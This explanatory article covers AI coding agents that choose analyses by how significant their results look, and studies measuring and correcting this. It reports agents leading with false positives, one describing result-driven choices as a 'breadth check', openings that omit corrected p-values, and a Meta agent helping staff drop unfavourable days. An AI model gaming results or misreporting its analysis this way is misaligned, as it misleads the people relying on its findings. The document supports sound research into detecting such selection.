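An agent can bias a result even when nobody tells it which conclusion to prefer. If it sees several results before deciding which to report, it may choose an analysis because its result looks strong. The reported p-value then overstates the evidence, even if the analysis is sound and the agent describes it accurately.

### Sound analyses, invalid p-values

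Suppose the reading programme has no effect. If an analyst fixes a sound analysis in advance, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it will be 0.05 or less in 5% of datasets. Now suppose an agent can report the effect on either reading or maths, and reports reading with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the p-value for reading. Among the datasets where it reports reading, 9.75% have a p-value of 0.05 or less, the same rate as in the earlier example with boys and girls.

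In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) measured how strongly the agents of November 2026 select for significant results. They simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice, and set every effect to zero. They asked the agent for "one compelling, defensible finding" and told it to explore the data as it saw fit. Claude Opus 5.5 led with a significant result in 54% of its reports, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

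On fresh data with no effect, programs that Luna had written for similar trials gave a significant result 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, as they should, so the analyses themselves were not the problem.

These rates apply when agents are asked for a finding. With 18 independent results, at least one would be significant by chance 60% of the time, and the agents could also look at subgroups. The rates don't apply to a narrow question, because a fixed estimand leaves an agent much less to choose from.

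### Selective replay

Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on subsamples of the data to estimate how much its choice depends on the result:

1. Save the prompt, the agent's settings, the program for the chosen analysis and its p-value, *u*.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data, for instance a tenth of the full size.
3. Run the saved program on each subsample. A subsample is favourable if its p-value is *u* or less.
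4. Start a fresh copy of the agent, with the original prompt, on a number of favourable subsamples and a number of the others.
5. Ask each copy which statistical model and null hypothesis it chose, and record whether they match the original ones.
6. Compare how often the copies chose the original analysis in the two groups, and correct the p-value.

The copies have to treat each subsample as an ordinary dataset. A standard bootstrap would include some people twice, which an agent might notice. In early trials, copies spent time on mismatches between the sample sizes in the codebook and the file, so the researchers adjusted the codebook. The subsamples are small because something in the full dataset led the agent to this analysis, and a large subsample would probably have the same feature.

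The correction follows from Bayes' rule. A reader needs to know how often the p-value would be this low among the datasets where the agent chooses this analysis:

Pr(*p* ≤ *u* | chosen) = Pr(*p* ≤ *u*) × Pr(chosen | *p* ≤ *u*) / Pr(chosen)

If there is no effect and the p-value is valid for a fixed analysis, Pr(*p* ≤ *u*) is *u*. The remaining ratio is the *selection multiplier*, *λ*, which is the rate at which the agent picks the analysis when its result looks favourable, divided by the rate at which it picks that analysis overall. The corrected p-value is therefore *u* × *λ*. If an agent picks an analysis on 60% of favourable datasets and 30% of all datasets, the multiplier is 2 and a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, the multiplier is 1 and the p-value stays the same.

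The copies don't give the overall rate directly, because the evaluator deliberately runs more of them on favourable subsamples than chance would produce. If *a*₁ is the rate on favourable subsamples and *a*₀ the rate on the others, the overall rate is *ua*₁ + (1 − *u*)*a*₀, and

corrected *p* = *ua*₁ / (*ua*₁ + (1 − *u*)*a*₀).

### Assumptions and cost

The correction is valid only under certain conditions:

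- **A fixed prompt.** If the user reads the results and then rewrites the prompt, the user is selecting too, and replaying the agent can't reproduce that.
- **A p-value that would be valid for the fixed analysis.** The method also assumes that each analysis has only one way to calculate its p-value.
- **Accurate code and reports.** The program has to do what the agent claims, and the matches have to be right.
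- **Independent units.** These can be people or whole schools, but the method doesn't cover time series or spatial data.
- **Stable selection.** The multiplier in the subsamples must be about as large as in the full dataset, or larger.
- **Repeated choices.** The agent has to pick the analysis often enough for the evaluator to estimate a rate.

The assumption about p-values leaves a serious gap because the matching step does not account for how the agent calculated its standard errors. An agent could choose whichever standard errors gave the lower p-value, and the correction would not detect it. In the football data, AI analysts' verdicts were more closely associated with this choice than with any other.

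Selection can also change with the size of the dataset. A benefit in maths might be clear enough in the full dataset for the agent to choose maths over reading, but undetectable in a tenth of the data. Running more copies of the agent wouldn't fix this.

The mathematical guarantee holds only as samples become large. Gunsilius and colleagues give a bound on the distortion from reusing data that the agent has already used to make its choice. But when each subsample is a tenth of the data and the agent picks an analysis 10% of the time, that bound allows the selection rate to be off by up to 34 percentage points. The simulations are therefore better evidence that the method works.

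Running the agent takes most of the time. The experiments used between 240 and about 3,000 copies per analysis. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the saved program took to run. Dividing the copies efficiently between the two groups cut the number needed by a factor of three to five.

### How well the correction works

The table shows how often GPT-6-Luna's results were significant before and after correction. For the real experiments, the researchers took data from three published studies and either randomly reassigned the treatment or invented a treatment.

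| Data | Datasets | Agent's p-value | After correction | Test fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials, no effect | 99 | 98.0% | 5.1% | 5% by design |
| Real experiments, no effect | 102 | 97.1% | 5.9% | 5% by design |
| Simulated trials, employment up 6.2 points | 99 | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated trials, employment up 9.6 points | 99 | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

*Percentage of datasets with a significant result at the 5% level.*

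The correction removes nearly all the false findings, but the 5.1% rate comes from only 5 of 99 datasets, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. In 19 of the 99 datasets, no copy chose the original analysis again. The method cannot produce an estimate in those cases and counts the result as not significant, which lowers the false-positive rate. Without them, the rate is 5 in 80, or about 6%.

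Luna's selection was extreme. Its copies chose the original analysis on 10.1% of favourable subsamples and 0.31% of the others. The median multiplier was 19, and at that value a result stays significant only if its original p-value was below about 0.003.

### Immigration and the minimum wage

Gunsilius and colleagues also applied the method to the immigration data. They asked Luna to write a brief for a team that works with pro-immigration groups and to lead with the most compelling finding. Luna compared six attitudes and chose support for the unemployed because it had "the clearest negative estimate" (*p* = 0.0123). This finding was unwelcome to the team, so Luna chose it for the strength of the result rather than to please the user. Opposing personas had shifted an older Claude model in Miao and colleagues' experiments, but they did not shift Luna or Claude Sonnet 5.5 on these data.

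Luna described the extra regressions in its log as a "breadth check", not a decision driven by results. But its copies chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and only 32 of 500 others. The formula gives a multiplier of 2.42 and a corrected p-value of 0.030, so the result remains significant. Its m-value of 0.23 shows that a result can be typical for such agents and still be selected. Each subsample contained only 16 of the 46 countries, which is few for Luna's type of standard error, so the multiplier may be imprecise.

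The other application used David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 data on 410 fast-food restaurants, collected before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. The prompt was to report the most statistically compelling of the defensible findings. Luna reported that the wage increase added about three employees per restaurant (*p* = 0.025). Its multiplier of 1.72 raised the p-value to 0.043. GPT-6.1-Sol's multiplier of 1.98 raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.053.

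Luna's copies could choose among several measures of employment and decide whether to adjust for the restaurant chain. They chose each option 2 to 12.6 times as often when it gave the most significant result as when it did not. Yet GPT-6.1-Sol reviewed their analyses and judged 98.5% of them sound.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of 1.00. It chose the same analysis on about 90% of subsamples, whether or not they were favourable, and nearly always declined to lead with the most compelling result. It sometimes recognised the study, but disguising the data barely changed the multiplier (1.01). The same model led with a false positive in 74% of the simulated trials, so an agent's multiplier on one task is a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

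### Why agents' own corrections aren't enough

Agents often correct their p-values for the number of tests they ran. The simplest method, the *Bonferroni correction*, multiplies each p-value by that number. The *Holm correction* is a less strict version.

A correction for multiple tests is valid if the analyst fixes the full list of tests before seeing the data. Agents instead count the tests they happened to run. On the minimum-wage data, Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In its runs on subsamples, it counted anywhere from 6 to 194. By Gelman and Loken's forking-paths argument, a valid list would also include the analyses Sol would have run on other data, and its copies reported 129 different analyses. Sol's list was therefore too short for a valid correction, even though correcting for those 26 tests already left the result far from significant.

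A correction for the number of tests also penalises an analysis that the agent would have reported anyway as much as one that it reports only when the result is significant. In 49 simulated trials with a real effect, Sol reported the same analysis each time. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 of the trials and made no correction in the other nine, and 30 of the 49 effects stayed significant. With a correction based on how Sol selects that analysis, 39 stayed significant.

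Agents also differ in whether they tell the reader about the problem. The table covers the simulated trials with no effect.

| Model | Significant lead finding | Corrected somewhere in the report | Corrected p-value in the opening | Opening warns that the finding fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 58% | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 100% | 25% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 100% | 7% | 65% |
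| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 96% | 10% | 54% |

*The last three columns are percentages of the reports with a significant lead finding.*

This makes the Claude models' false-positive rates less alarming, since more than half of those reports opened with a warning not to rely on the finding. But the agents never submitted the corrected p-value as their result, and software that collects p-values from many reports would miss the warnings.

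### Simpler safeguards

Replaying an agent hundreds of times is often impractical. Cheaper safeguards exist, but they deal with different kinds of selection.

| Safeguard | Stops or exposes | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed before the agent sees the data | Choosing an analysis by its result | A plan designed to favour one answer |
| Held-out data | Choosing an analysis by its result in the part the agent saw | A second attempt after a disappointing test |
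| Full logging | Searches through analyses that the agent ran | A choice made after a look at the data, with no alternatives run |
| Disclosed prompts | Hidden requests for a particular result | Selection that nobody asked for |
| Preregistering for a later model | Tuning a prompt until one model gives the wanted result | The later agent's own selection |

With an agent, an evaluator can enforce a plan by withholding the data file until the agent has submitted one. Gunsilius and colleagues acknowledge that a complete plan would solve the problem, but object that it gives up the flexibility that makes agents useful. A plan also offers less protection when the data are well known, because of leakage. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends registered plans for studies in which agents are the participants rather than the analysts.

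Holding out data preserves more of that flexibility. The agent explores one half of the data freely, and the evaluator then runs its program once on the other half. The resulting estimate is less precise because it uses only half the data. In the invented table for the reading programme, the top estimate of 2.8 points has a p-value of 0.02. The same estimate from half as many children would have a p-value of about 0.11.

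Gunsilius and colleagues set aside splitting the data because they think it restricts the agent too much, but it compares well with their own method, selective replay. A rough calculation suggests that, if the agent had picked the right outcome, a test on half of the simulated participants would detect the smaller employment effect 51% of the time and the larger one 86% of the time. When the agent had picked an outcome with a real effect, selective replay detected the smaller effect 56% of the time and the larger one 89% of the time, but it required 240 extra runs per analysis. Replay is more attractive when the dataset is too small to split, as with 46 countries.

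In the logs for the minimum-wage data, 98% of Luna's copies ran an analysis before they wrote any script. But a log doesn't correct the p-value, and it may leave out much of the agent's reasoning, because the GPT models provide only summaries of it.

Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should disclose their exact prompts just as they disclose code and data. Readers could then see whether the researcher asked for a particular result, and could rerun the prompt to see how typical the published answer is. But a researcher can also run a neutral prompt many times and publish the best run. If each run has a 30% chance of supporting the hypothesis, at least one of ten independent runs will support it 97% of the time. So researchers have to disclose every run as well as the prompt.

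### Preregistering for a later model

Registering a plan offers little protection if the researcher can run the model first. Someone who uses a language model to label data can try a hundred prompts and then register the one that gave the result they wanted. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers register the prompt, the settings, the analysis and a list of eligible model families, and use the first eligible model released after registration.

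The researchers tested this on two questions with known answers. One was what share of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which they took to be none. The other was how often the second of two daily food diaries contained fewer calories, which was half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, and counted a false effect if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, the effect did not recur on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In a test the researchers registered themselves, it did not recur in 6 of 7 cases. The median wait for a new model would have been about ten days.

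A better test of the method is whether a combination that worked on one model had any advantage on the next. For the diaries, 27% of such combinations worked again, but 24% of all combinations produced a false effect, so tuning the prompt gained the researcher almost nothing. For the reviews, some of the advantage carried over, since 26% worked again, compared with 12% of all combinations. The diary threshold is also easy to reach by luck, since a fair coin gives at least 53 heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time.

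Thomas and colleagues studied models that label data, not agents that choose an analysis. Applied to an AI analyst, the method would make it harder to tune a prompt to one model's quirks. But a plain instruction to find the strongest result would probably work just as well on other models.

### Selection in company experiments

In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares how they respond. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff interpret such tests. Fixed code calculates every figure the agent reports, which guards against invented numbers. Selection is still possible because the agent decides which procedures to run.

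Staff usually hope that a new version has worked, and in several sessions the agent helped them make it look that way, for instance by recommending that they leave out unfavourable days. Some staff asked whether any seven-day period showed a significant effect, and a four-week test contains 22 such periods. The agent can do this search in seconds, though it would once have taken an analyst hours.

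Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across measures or periods, and for exclusions that staff added or tests they extended after seeing the results. Staff can still search freely when tracing a fault, but they are supposed to base launch decisions on measures, success criteria and a duration fixed before the test began. Daley and colleagues don't report how often the agent went along with requests for such searches, exclusions or extensions, or whether the audits have made this rarer.
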